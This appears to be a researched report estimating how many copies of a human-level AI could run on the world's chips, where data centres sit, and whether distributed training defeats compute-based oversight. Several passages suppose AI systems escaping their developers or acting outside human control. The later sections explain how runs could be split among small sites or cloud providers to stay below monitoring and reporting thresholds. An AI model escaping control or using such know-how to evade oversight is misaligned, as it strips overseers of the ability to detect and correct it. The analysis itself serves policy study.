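| All AI chips sold | 20 million | 290 million |

Going from one cluster to every chip in the world multiplies the count by 200. Using one developer's whole fleet accounts for much of that increase, since OpenAI's fleet was 17 times the size of the cluster and the world's stock was only about 11 times the size of OpenAI's. The ratio of 15 workers per chip is much less certain than the chip counts, with a 90% interval from just under 1 to about 600. The counts in the bottom rows are also somewhat high, since many of the world's older chips run large models poorly.

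### Who uses the chips and who owns them

The fleet sizes are Epoch AI's estimates for five American labs, published in September 2026. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, 0.6 million. DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 to 2.5 million, because outsiders don't know how Google divides its chips between DeepMind and the rest of its business. OpenAI split its computing about evenly between research and serving customers.

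Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five labs together probably use less than half of the world's operating chips. Its median estimates for September add up to 38% if chips take three months to go from sale to operation, and to 51% if they take six, so "less than half" is likely but not certain. The remaining chips are used to recommend videos and advertisements, generate images, run openly released models and serve many smaller developers. A company with human-level AI would have to displace these uses to run its systems on most of the world's chips.

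Cloud companies own virtually all of the computing capacity that OpenAI and Anthropic use, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. All of them except Meta are big cloud providers, so most of the world's AI chips belong to companies much like Byrnes's company C.

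This weakens the course post's reasoning that a developer probably wouldn't have easy access to computers it had not built itself, since OpenAI and Anthropic rely almost entirely on such computers. If a security rule confined the system to hardware its developer owned, either company would have almost no hardware to run it on. Their models also run outside the fleets they control. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to Claude on their own services, which accounted for roughly 10% of Anthropic's computing in 2025. Ownership may change. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic's stock-market filing includes plans for its own data centres.

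Google could expand without outbidding anyone. It holds about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world's total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*. About half of its AI computing goes to its cloud business. Google could roughly triple DeepMind's fleet by giving it all the computing that Google now rents out or uses for other products. That would be enough for 73 million workers at the ratio used in the table. But Google would have to break its agreements with cloud customers, including Anthropic, and stop running much of the software behind its advertising.

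### Could one developer outbid everyone else?

Something like Byrnes's auction has already happened on a small scale. In 2026 Anthropic, whose AI was popular, agreed to rent all of the Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 from its rival xAI. Colossus 1 has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, which xAI had used for its own models. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic will pay up to $15 billion a year, more than twice what it spent on cloud computing in 2025. If the full $15 billion were for Colossus 1 alone, the price would be $5.70 per H100-equivalent an hour, while an H100 rented for a little over $2 in 2024. The true price is lower because the deal includes chips in Colossus 2, but Anthropic may still be paying a large premium. Rents for AI chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, and Epoch AI thinks Anthropic and OpenAI are the most likely cause.

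The auction argument also works only if human-level copies are cheap to run. An engineer costs about $120 an hour, enough to rent 32 H100s at the hourly price of $3.75 used in earlier sections. If a human-equivalent needs a fifth of a chip, the median from Epoch AI's October estimate, its developer can pay far more than today's price for chips and still make a profit. If a human-equivalent costs ten times as much as a person, as in Greenblatt's scenario, the developer loses money on each chip it rents for ordinary work. The profit margin would also shrink as copies multiplied, because hundreds of millions of new workers would push down the price of their work.

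Another commenter under the course post objected that chips running human-level AI earn money only when customers decide to pay for the work, and that cloud companies can't simply drop their contracts with other clients. The commenter thought a company that could outbid the whole world would already have transformed the economy, so Byrnes was describing a later stage. In the first round of buying, the developer would get only a small fraction of the world's computing, though even that could enormously increase the number of AI systems.

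The cost of renting chips supports the objection about customers. Renting all the world's AI chips that Anthropic did not already have at the end of 2025 would cost roughly $330 to $660 billion a year, at $2 to $4 per H100-equivalent an hour. Anthropic's annualised revenue was approaching $45 billion in May 2026. If revenue grew tenfold a year, as it did in 2025, and Anthropic spent all of it on chips, the company could afford that many in about a year, but by then the world would have nearly three times as many chips.

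A developer also takes a risk when it rents chips before it has the sales to pay for them. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has committed to huge cloud bills while its customers can leave at any time. Byrnes includes "company founder" among the jobs human-level AI could do, so it might not have to wait for employers to hire it. Companies it founded would still need customers, but they could win them by selling ordinary products more cheaply.

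Contracts tie up a lot of computing capacity for years. *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (Dina, 2026) describes an agreement that reserves 457 megawatts of AMD chips for OpenAI for six years. Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft at least $276.2 billion whether or not it uses the computing, according to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026). If another company built the first human-level system, it could use these chips only by persuading OpenAI or Anthropic to give them up, as Anthropic persuaded xAI to do.

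However, contracts on existing chips quickly become less important while the stock is growing this fast. If the number of chips triples in a year, today's chips will be a third of the total by the end of that year, so most of the competition is over chips that nobody has installed yet. The leading labs have reserved many of those too. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that by the end of June 2026, Anthropic had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not started. If one of these labs builds the first human-level system, its contracts will help it expand.

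For the first few months, though, labs can run copies only on chips that are already installed in data centers. *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers* (Uko, 2026) reports that both companies were looking for sites of only 20 to 30 megawatts because their giant projects were running late. Other buyers are short of chips too. In April 2026, Axios' *AI's compute wars* reported that the large cloud companies would spend nearly $700 billion that year and that the industry was still not buying enough computing to meet demand.

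Byrnes is probably right that a developer with cheap human-level AI would expand far beyond its training cluster, but it probably could not buy most of the world's chips within months, as the commenter argues. A reasonable starting figure for a commercial launch is therefore all the chips the developer already has, plus whatever it can rent at short notice.

### Would a pause or a chip shortage keep the number small?

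The course post's writers replied to Byrnes that the confined period could be long. Besides the plateau, pause or war over Taiwan already mentioned, they suggested that developers might hold back voluntarily and that training the next generation of systems might take a long time.

Byrnes answered that most of these would slow the development of better systems or the production of new chips, but that copying an existing system onto existing chips requires neither. Every chip already installed would keep running during a war over Taiwan, and he expected governments at war to be especially eager to steal a rival's technology. He accepted that voluntary restraint could, with luck, prevent an escape, a leak or a buying spree, but thought that less cautious companies would catch up within months.

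The writers conceded that a plateau would not prevent theft, but thought a barely human-level system would be less likely to escape than a much more capable one. They also argued that a pause might cover every company near the frontier, in which case the first developer would have human-level AI and its competitors would be just short of it.

Byrnes has the stronger argument here, except on pauses. A pause on training alone would let developers run as many copies as they like, but one that also limits use could keep the number down for as long as governments enforce it. In a chip shortage, the number could grow only through better software or by taking chips from other users, so who controls the existing chips would matter for years.

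Byrnes also doubted that the confined period matters much. He expected the developer to spend it on benchmarks, research, making money and meetings, and thought none of this would prepare the world to withstand systems outside human control. His argument is a reason to care more about the later, larger population, but it doesn't change how many copies would exist at the start.

### How many developers would have one?

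If several companies reach human level at about the same time, the total number of systems depends on how many chips each company has, so multiplying one company's population by the number of companies can mislead. The five labs together had 3.5 times as many chips as OpenAI. Adding the other four labs would therefore multiply the population by 3.5 if OpenAI were first, and by ten if SpaceXAI were first.

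Openly released models could spread human-level AI much further. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* reports that in October 2026 the best open model at cybersecurity, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores of the best closed models from six to seven months earlier. If the same lag applied to human-level AI, any owner of suitable chips could run such a system about half a year after the first one, without having to bid against its developer. If the first developer's stock of chips were growing fourfold a year, it would have about doubled by then.

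Six to seven months fits Byrnes's expectation of a short confined period. But cybersecurity is only one field, and an open model may take longer to match the best closed ones at a whole job. The model's developer might also decide not to release it. Money also constrains the companies that are catching up, since China's six leading AI firms earn only about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together.

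### What if the developer keeps the system to itself?

Axios reported on 24 November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest models. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only.

When Dean forecast internal use in April 2025, he gave a commercial reason, which was that the leading company would delay releases in 2027 because its models would be so valuable for speeding up its own research. He projected that the share of its computing that serves customers would fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for internal work other than training runs would rise from 25% to 63%. Serving customers would still take far more chips than in 2024, since the company's fleet would be about 60 times as large.

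A developer that doesn't sell its human-level system can't use revenue from it to outbid other buyers for chips. It would have to pay for new chips with money from investors and older models, and those older models would still need the chips that serve customers. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have left the research half of its fleet, enough for about 13 million AI workers if it stopped all other research computing. That would be unlikely, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. If OpenAI gave the AI workers the 6% of its total computing that Dean projects for 2027, they would have about 105,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 1.5 million workers.

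That is almost exactly the count for a single training cluster, so the course post's small starting number would be about right for a system that stays inside the company. The number would be small because the developer chose to keep the system internal, rather than because of a shortage of rentable chips, which is the post's explanation. Internal use would probably also give the developer a longer lead, because rivals could not train their models on the system's answers, although the system could still be stolen or escape.

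### How fast would the number grow?

The world's stock of AI computing roughly tripled in 2025. If it kept tripling every year, and each copy still needed the same amount of computing, the number of copies the world could run would double about every seven and a half months. Growth has since slowed to 2.6-fold a year. Epoch AI finds that the amount of computing added each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, compared with about sixfold in 2023.

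The leading labs' computing has been growing faster than the world's total. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing quadrupled in 2024 and again in 2025. Forecasts from May 2026 put OpenAI and Anthropic at 5 to 6 gigawatts each by the end of the year, which would roughly quadruple OpenAI's computing again. OpenAI would then have about 7 million H100-equivalents, enough to run about 100 million AI workers at 15 per chip.

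Better software would add to this growth. At the threefold annual gain from algorithms that Gundlach and colleagues estimated, a developer whose fleet quadrupled in a year could run 12 times as many copies by the end of it. That would turn 25 million workers into 300 million, slightly more than every AI chip sold by the end of 2025 could supply at the original ratio. With more chips but no better software, reaching 300 million would take about 21 months. So the developer could reach the population Byrnes had in mind within one to two years without displacing any other user.

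No lab can outgrow the rest of the industry forever. In Epoch AI's example, two leading labs together start with 20% of the world's computing and grow a third faster than the total each year. Their share doubles in two and a half years and reaches about 80% within five. Dean expected the leading company alone to reach 15–20% by the end of 2027. He forecast that it would use 9% in late 2025, while Epoch AI estimates OpenAI's share at 10–15% at the end of that year, so concentration has matched or slightly exceeded his forecast.

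Once the labs have taken most of the available computing, they can add chips only as fast as manufacturers make them. Spending on AI chips and data centres will reach a rate of nearly $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world's output. Once the labs reach that limit, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year to keep their computing growing fourfold a year. Epoch AI thinks this would be feasible only if AI had begun to speed up economic growth dramatically.

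## Where are the data centres that could train and run them?

The five largest AI data centres in operation are all in the United States. Epoch AI estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements, and in late November 2026 it covered 99 worldwide. The table lists the top five by computing power, plus the older Colossus 1. IT power is the electricity the computers can draw, excluding cooling.

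| Site | Owner of the chips | User | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Anthropic, Cursor | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |
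| Colossus 1, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | Anthropic | 340 MW | 276,000 |

New Carlisle would rank second by electricity. It runs Amazon's Trainium2 chips, which provide about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,240 for the Nvidia chips at Abilene.

Google owns more AI chips than any other company, but it spreads them over many medium-sized sites. In Epoch AI's data from June 2026, fourteen Google sites together had about 1.8 million H100-equivalents, and the largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, had about 310,000.

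Most of these places are big enough to train a current frontier model. A run at Anthropic's limit of 10^26 operations would need about 39,000 H100s for 100 days, and nearly forty sites in the June data had at least that many. Nesov guesses that Anthropic's delayed larger run would need about 580,000 H100s. Only the top five sites have that much computing power, and the run would take up more than half of each one except Colossus 2.

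By late November, two sites, New Carlisle and Colossus 2, had at least a gigawatt of IT power. New Carlisle reached 1,037 MW on about 19 October. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* infers that date from when the roofs of the last two buildings were finished, allowing about nine months from then to full operation. It is less clear when Colossus 2 passed a gigawatt. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put it at 946 MW on 6 November, and the estimate was 1,246 MW by 23 November. Either SpaceXAI switched on new equipment that month, or Epoch AI learned of equipment that was already running.

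Some announcements include cooling and other overheads, which makes a gigawatt easier to reach. With Epoch AI's usual allowances for these (20% extra for Amazon, 40% for SpaceXAI), New Carlisle passed a gigawatt in March and Colossus 2 by mid-June. Abilene draws about 1.2 gigawatts on this measure, now that all eight buildings are probably running. These dates are uncertain because about one in five of Epoch AI's power estimates is wrong by more than a factor of 1.4. New Carlisle's true IT power could easily be anywhere from 740 to 1,450 MW.

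The record for computing power at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown 3.3-fold a year, somewhat faster than the world's total. But individual projects often run late. In June, Epoch AI expected Prometheus to have a million H100-equivalents by October and a new site at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to open in mid-November with 990,000. By 23 November, Prometheus was still at 770,000 and Cedar Rapids had not entered the top five.

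### What share do the ten largest sites have?

The top five sites add up to 4.85 million H100-equivalents. In the June data, the next five appear to be Amazon's Madison site in Mississippi (510,000), DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia (490,000), Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin (450,000), Google's Pryor site (310,000) and Colossus 1 (276,000). All ten add up to 6.9 million. The figures for Madison and Nusajaya include expansions due in the autumn. If both are late, the total is about 6.4 million.

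For the world total, Epoch AI estimated that 12 to 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. At the latest growth rate of 2.6-fold a year, the total would be 2.4 times as large eleven months later, or 29 to 38 million. The ten largest sites therefore have

**6.4 to 6.9 million ÷ 29 to 38 million = 17% to 24%**

of the world's operating AI computing. Colossus 2 alone has 4–5%.

Power capacity gives a similar estimate for the top five sites. They have 4.4 of the 15.7 gigawatts of IT power at all the sites Epoch AI covers, or 28%. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* put the covered sites' share of the world's AI computing at 44% in September, when the list had 86 sites. Multiplying the two percentages gives the top five about 12% of the world's AI computing, close to the 13–17% from chip counts.

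AI computing does not seem to have become much more concentrated in a year. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* found that thirteen large American sites had about 15% of all the AI computing delivered so far. By the same count of delivered chips, the ten largest sites now have 13–14%. More than half of the world's AI computing is at sites that Epoch AI has not found or that are too small for its list. Few of the missing sites are likely to be very large, since Epoch AI looks for the biggest ones first.

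### Which countries have the chips?

*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) distinguishes between how much AI computing is on a country's territory, which country's companies own it, and which country's companies designed the chips. For human-level AI, it also matters who uses the chips. Each of these can involve a different country. At Sines in Portugal, the British company Nscale owns chips that Microsoft uses. At Stargate UAE, the Emirati company G42 will own the chips and OpenAI will use them.

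The United States had 77.6% of the computing power in the 482 AI clusters tallied in Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography*, and China had 10.8%. The tally uses Epoch AI's data up to 2025 and includes only clusters whose location and performance are known. The percentages are rough because that kind of data covered perhaps 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to a scenario about European policy, puts Europe's share at 5%.

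Far more countries have some AI chips. The Oxford researchers studied nine cloud companies with about 70% of the world market. According to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, they found AI chips in 132 of the 225 cloud regions (clusters of large, connected data centres) they counted. Those 132 regions were in 33 countries, 24 of which had hardware for training AI. The count treats every region equally, whether it has a few hundred chips or a hundred thousand, and leaves out private sites such as Colossus 2.

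Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, and they have some of it abroad. Chinese companies owned about 1.16 million H100-equivalents at that time, up from 244,000 two years before, according to New York Times figures quoted in Chip Briefing's *Weekly*. That was about 6% of all the AI computing sold, and less than Colossus 2 has now. The cluster tally's figure of 10.8% is probably higher because its sample is small. Chinese-owned chips abroad don't explain the gap, since they would widen it.

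Ownership matters partly because American and Chinese laws let each government demand data from its own companies, wherever they store it. A country that hosts an American company's data centre therefore does not have sole legal authority over the data in it.

All six sites in the table above serve American companies. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* points out that outsiders often can't be sure who is using a site once it is running, and in the June data several other large sites, including Nusajaya, have no named user. Any figure for the share of AI computing that Chinese companies use, rather than own, would have to include chips they rent in other countries.

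### Power, permits and local consent

A data centre's distance from its users matters very little. A signal takes about 12 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York and 50 to Tokyo, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer. Epoch AI estimates that even a data centre on the Moon would add only about two seconds of delay.

Electricity matters much more. Epoch AI expected AI data centres in the United States to need 20 to 30 gigawatts by late 2027. Thirty gigawatts is about 5% of average electricity generation in the United States and 2.5% in China, but about 25% in Japan, 50% in France and 90% in Britain. Smaller countries can therefore host a few gigawatt-scale data centres, but most could not soon host as much capacity as the United States.

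Getting power quickly matters more to a site than the price of the power, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* (2026). It estimates that opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. A company should be willing to pay at least double the American price of electricity to open a year sooner. If the cost is proportional to the site's size, a year's delay at a gigawatt site would cost about $5 billion.

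Companies' choices fit this. The first building at Abilene went from land clearing to full operation in sixteen months, partly on gas turbines at the site. Colossus 2 had its first 110,000 chips running less than eight months after land clearing began next to an existing building. Its gas turbines stand just across the state border in Mississippi, possibly because approval was faster there, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Amazon chose New Carlisle for its transmission lines and helpful local government, according to DataCenterNews. Sites with power rarely stay free for long. When OpenAI dropped its plan to expand at Abilene, Microsoft took an adjacent 900-megawatt site, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* reports.

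Speed also helps to explain the interest in the Gulf. The United Arab Emirates and the United States top the Carnegie Endowment's ranking of countries, largely because big projects move fastest there. In June, Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE to open in December 2026 with about 250,000 H100-equivalents and to have 2 million by the start of 2028. That would be more than Colossus 2 is due to have when complete.

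Saudi Arabia's plans are less certain. The developer DataVolt signed a $5 billion agreement for a 1.5-gigawatt campus at Neom, with the first 300 megawatts due in 2028, according to Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers. At Abilene's cost of about $38 million per megawatt, chips included, $5 billion would pay for only about 130 megawatts, so most of the money for the campus would have to come later.

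In the United States, opposition from people who live near proposed sites has become an obstacle to building data centres. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centres, according to a CNBC count cited in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (November 2026). Capital B's *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (November 2026) reports that the industry won only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents objected to higher electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

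The measures apply to construction, so they have little effect on the sites in the table. They will probably mainly affect where the next sites are built. A developer that loses a vote can look for another town, but by Carnegie's figures a year spent looking is expensive, and countries with fewer local vetoes become more attractive.

### Export rules and China's sites

China has enough electricity for a very large fleet of AI systems, but it lacks the chips, because the United States does not let Nvidia sell its best ones there and Chinese manufacturers make far fewer. In 2026 Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei, according to Epoch AI, and gets nearly three times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so the gap in computing power is around 200-fold. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also finds a large gap, with even a hundredfold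 increase in Huawei's production by 2027 leaving it with less than half of Nvidia's output. Epoch AI projects that the gap will narrow to about 100-fold by 2028.

The United States licensed sales of Nvidia's H200 to China, and Nvidia had orders, but it had not delivered any when Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* appeared in 2026. American regulators required Chinese buyers to use the chips only inside China, while the Chinese government had told its companies to use Nvidia hardware only in their operations abroad.

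Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia chips in other countries, but a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026) that advanced AI chips need a licence if they are used in a data centre that provides Chinese companies with a significant amount of computing, even when neither the building nor the owner is Chinese. The Chinese developer Moonshot expects that losing all such access would double the time between its major releases to a year or more, according to unnamed sources in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026).

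The rule leaves Chinese developers more dependent on sites at home, which are small by American standards. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia with about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of IT power. It needs about 2.6 times as much electricity as Abilene for the same computing power. On 6 November, Epoch AI put the Huawei site's capacity at 7% of Colossus 2's, or 5.5% using the later figure for Colossus 2. Alibaba's site at Zhangbei is larger, with about 130,000 H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's June data, but Huawei should have about 141,000 at Horinger by early 2028.

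China also has a policy of moving computing west, where electricity is cheaper. Under it, Inner Mongolia has signed about $27 billion of AI computing projects, according to The Next Web's *DeepSeek plans large Huawei chip order for new Inner Mongolia data centre*. DeepSeek is building a data centre of roughly one gigawatt there, in Ulanqab, which could partly open in late 2027 or early 2028. TechNode (2026) reports that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei Ascend 950DT chips, though the schedule depends on how many Huawei can make.

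Epoch AI's projections for Horinger imply that each of those chips is worth about half an H100, so DeepSeek's order would equal about 80,000 H100s. DeepSeek plans to use them only to run its models. At the previous section's ratio of about 15 workers per H100-equivalent, they could do the work of more than a million people, if Huawei's chips run models as well as their arithmetic speed suggests.

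## Would the need for computing confine them to a few data centres?

Training the first human-level AI system will probably take a large cluster of chips, though the cluster need not be in one place. Running a copy afterwards should take far less computing power. Some plans for controlling AI nevertheless depend on governments finding every powerful system by watching a few very large buildings. They assume that training such a system takes a huge cluster of closely connected chips, that few sites have one, that running the system takes a similar site, and that the owners will keep the weights there.

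Writers on AI policy usually defend only parts of this argument. *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain* (2026) summarises a 2024 argument by Sastry and colleagues that computing is a good target for regulation because it is detectable, excludable (an owner can deny it to others), quantifiable and dependent on a concentrated supply chain. Most monitoring schemes assume that frontier training happens in identifiable central data centres, which *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls "increasingly fragile". The claim about running the systems appears in *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI*, where Byrnes rejects the view that the first human-level systems will be so inefficient that they only just run on the world's biggest cluster.

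### Why training usually happens in one place

During training, groups of chips work on different parts of a batch of text and calculate how the weights should change. They then combine their results and update the weights before starting the next batch. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that the chips have to update one another several times a second.

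A large model also needs many chips to hold it. *Expert parallelism at hero scale* (Wojdyla, 2026) puts the memory needed for training at 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips store each weight at two levels of precision, along with its latest adjustment and records of earlier ones. Training a model with 535 billion parameters therefore takes about 8.6 terabytes of memory. One Nvidia B200 chip holds about 0.2 terabytes, so at least 44 chips have to share a single copy.

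Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for this method. At a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits a second, computers training DeepSeek-V3 would need eight days to exchange one update, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). The actual training run took about 235,000 updates, which at that rate would take about 5,000 years.

Even at a single site, a training run can grow only so large before moving data takes up most of the time. In 2024, Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* put that limit at about 2 × 10^28 operations for a three-month run. That is about 200 times the 10^26 operations that Anthropic gives as the upper limit for most of its 2026 models, so this limit is unlikely to hold back a system that arrives in the next year or two.

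### Splitting a run between a company's own sites

*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes between distributed training, which uses several clusters, and decentralised training, in which a community contributes the computers. Large companies already use distributed training. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 between nearby buildings, and Nvidia tested the training of a 340-billion-parameter model at two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart, according to Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*.

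The same article describes how a company could spread a 10-gigawatt training run over 23 sites in the eastern United States. The run would use 5 × 10^28 operations to train a model with 72 trillion parameters. The sites would take about five seconds to process each batch and about 220 milliseconds to exchange updates round a 4,800-kilometre fibre network. The links would need 30 times the capacity of a large transatlantic cable. Even so, the run would take at most 5% longer than at one site, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the price of the data centres.

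Epoch AI expects companies to prefer a single campus as long as they can get enough power there. Long links between sites add points of failure, and building in many places means dealing with many authorities. It expects companies to choose several sites only above about 10 gigawatts.

A government could still find a run of that size, because each of the 23 sites would draw 300 to 800 megawatts and dedicated cables would connect them. A run of 10^26 operations would be much easier to overlook. It would take about 39,000 H100s for 100 days, which would need only about 31 megawatts at the Abilene site's ratio of computing to electricity. Ten sites could share the run at about 3 megawatts each. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns of "compute structuring", in which a developer divides a run among several cloud companies to keep each part below the reporting threshold, as money launderers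 do with bank deposits.

### Training with less communication

In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, that greatly reduces the traffic between sites. Each site holds a full copy of the model and trains it on its own data for many steps before contacting the others. With M sites, the combined change is

**Δ = (1/M) × sum over sites of (weights at the start − that site's weights now)**

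The sites use Δ to update the shared weights, then all continue training from the updated weights. If they communicate once every 500 steps instead of after every step, they need about one five-hundredth of the bandwidth, and the model is only slightly worse.

The loss grows with the number of sites. Training at eight sites instead of one has the same effect as cutting the training computing by a factor of 1.5. Epoch AI extrapolates this to a factor of six for 10,000 sites, although the data only go up to eight.

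The original DiLoCo still makes fast sites wait for slow or broken ones. In a newer version, Decoupled DiLoCo, a coordinating program collects updates from whichever sites are ready and continues without the rest. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google used it to train a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States. The links carried 2 to 5 gigabits a second, roughly what existing connections between data centres can provide, and training was more than 20 times as fast as with conventional synchronisation. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits a second instead of 198. Models trained with it averaged 64.1% on a set of benchmarks, against 64.4% for ordinary training.

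*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a simulation of 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year, so that one failed every 26 seconds. Eight independent groups of chips spent 88% of their time on useful work, compared with 58% for a single cluster that could drop its broken parts and continue. Companies therefore have a reason to adopt the method even when all their chips are in one place.

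These experiments were small by frontier standards. The model in the main failure test had 5 billion parameters and trained on a trillion tokens, which took about 3 × 10^22 operations, or a three-thousandth of 10^26. The method matched ordinary training at every size up to 9 billion parameters, and the researchers found that its performance relative to ordinary training improved as models grew. These results are encouraging for training a frontier model this way, but the experiments did not test the method at that scale.

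### Training over the internet

Decentralised projects use similar methods to train models on computers that belong to different people. The table compares three such models with two trained on conventional clusters. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores 25%. The operation counts come from the 6ND formula.

| Model | Trained | Parameters | Tokens | Operations | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
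| INTELLECT-1 | Over the internet | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | 32.7% |
| Consilience | Over the internet | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | Over the internet | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | 67.1% |
| LLM360 K2 | In a cluster | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.5 × 10^23 | 65.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | In a cluster | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 65.6% |

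The company Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100s in 14 groups. The groups worked separately for about 38 minutes at a time, then spent seven minutes exchanging results, so communication took about 16% of the time.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger run that anyone with eight B200s could join. Participants exchanged results every 30 steps. They sent only the largest changes to the weights, rounded to two bits each, which made the messages more than 146 times smaller. To keep out cheats, a program tested whether contributions improved the model's predictions. The finished model did about as well as Llama 2 70B, which Meta released in 2023, although differences in training data make the comparison rough.

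Home computers could not have joined, because every participant had to hold the whole model. At 16 bytes per parameter, its 72 billion parameters take up 1.15 of the 1.6 terabytes of memory in eight B200s. A trillion-parameter model would need about 80 B200s per participant. Another company, Pluralis, avoids this requirement by dividing the model between computers, but its largest published model has only 8 billion parameters.

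Reinforcement learning is easier to spread out, because much of the work is running the model on practice tasks. The computers doing this can use a version of the model that is a few updates old. For INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect combined the output of more than 800 groups of chips, and the chips running the model did four times as much computing as the chips updating it. But the company trained the larger INTELLECT-3 in a conventional cluster.

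In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest training runs over the internet had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest frontier runs. Their computing had grown 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold at the frontier, but Epoch AI doubted that they would catch up this decade. It thought the main obstacle was getting enough computers. At its peak speed, Folding@home, the biggest volunteer computing project so far, could have performed 2 × 10^25 operations in 100 days, about as many as GPT-4's training took.

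Anthropic's disclosure a year later makes the gap look smaller. Before allowing for losses, a run of 10^26 operations in 100 days would need a network about 13 times as fast as Templar, the largest that Epoch AI found. Epoch AI thinks such networks could grow 30- to 3,000-fold. An internet project might therefore manage a run of that size within a few years, but it would lack Anthropic's data, algorithms and research programme. The first human-level system is much more likely to come from a company with its own large fleet of chips.

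Some large models can be trained without an enormous site. The open research project Marin began training a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, in August 2026. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, expected the main stage of training to last about three months. The project is using 792 Nvidia chips in 11 racks, for a total of about 2.7 × 10^24 operations, according to a Chinese report, 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). Eleven racks draw about 2 megawatts. The run requires about a fortieth of 10^26 operations, but more than five times as many as Covenant-72B's.

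### One copy needs a server, not a data centre

Running a model takes much less memory than training it, because the chips need to hold only the weights and the text of each session. A model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte. A server with eight B200s has 1.6 terabytes of memory, so it could hold the model and about 130 sessions of 128,000 tokens each. This assumes that each token takes as much memory as in Kimi K2.6.

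The first human-level model might be much larger than that. The table shows how many B200s are needed to hold the weights of several models, including the largest from earlier sections.

| Model | Parameters | B200s to hold the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 1 trillion | 6 |
| A 2030 model under the Chinchilla rule | 40 trillion | 200 |
| Epoch AI's 10-gigawatt example | 72 trillion | 360 |
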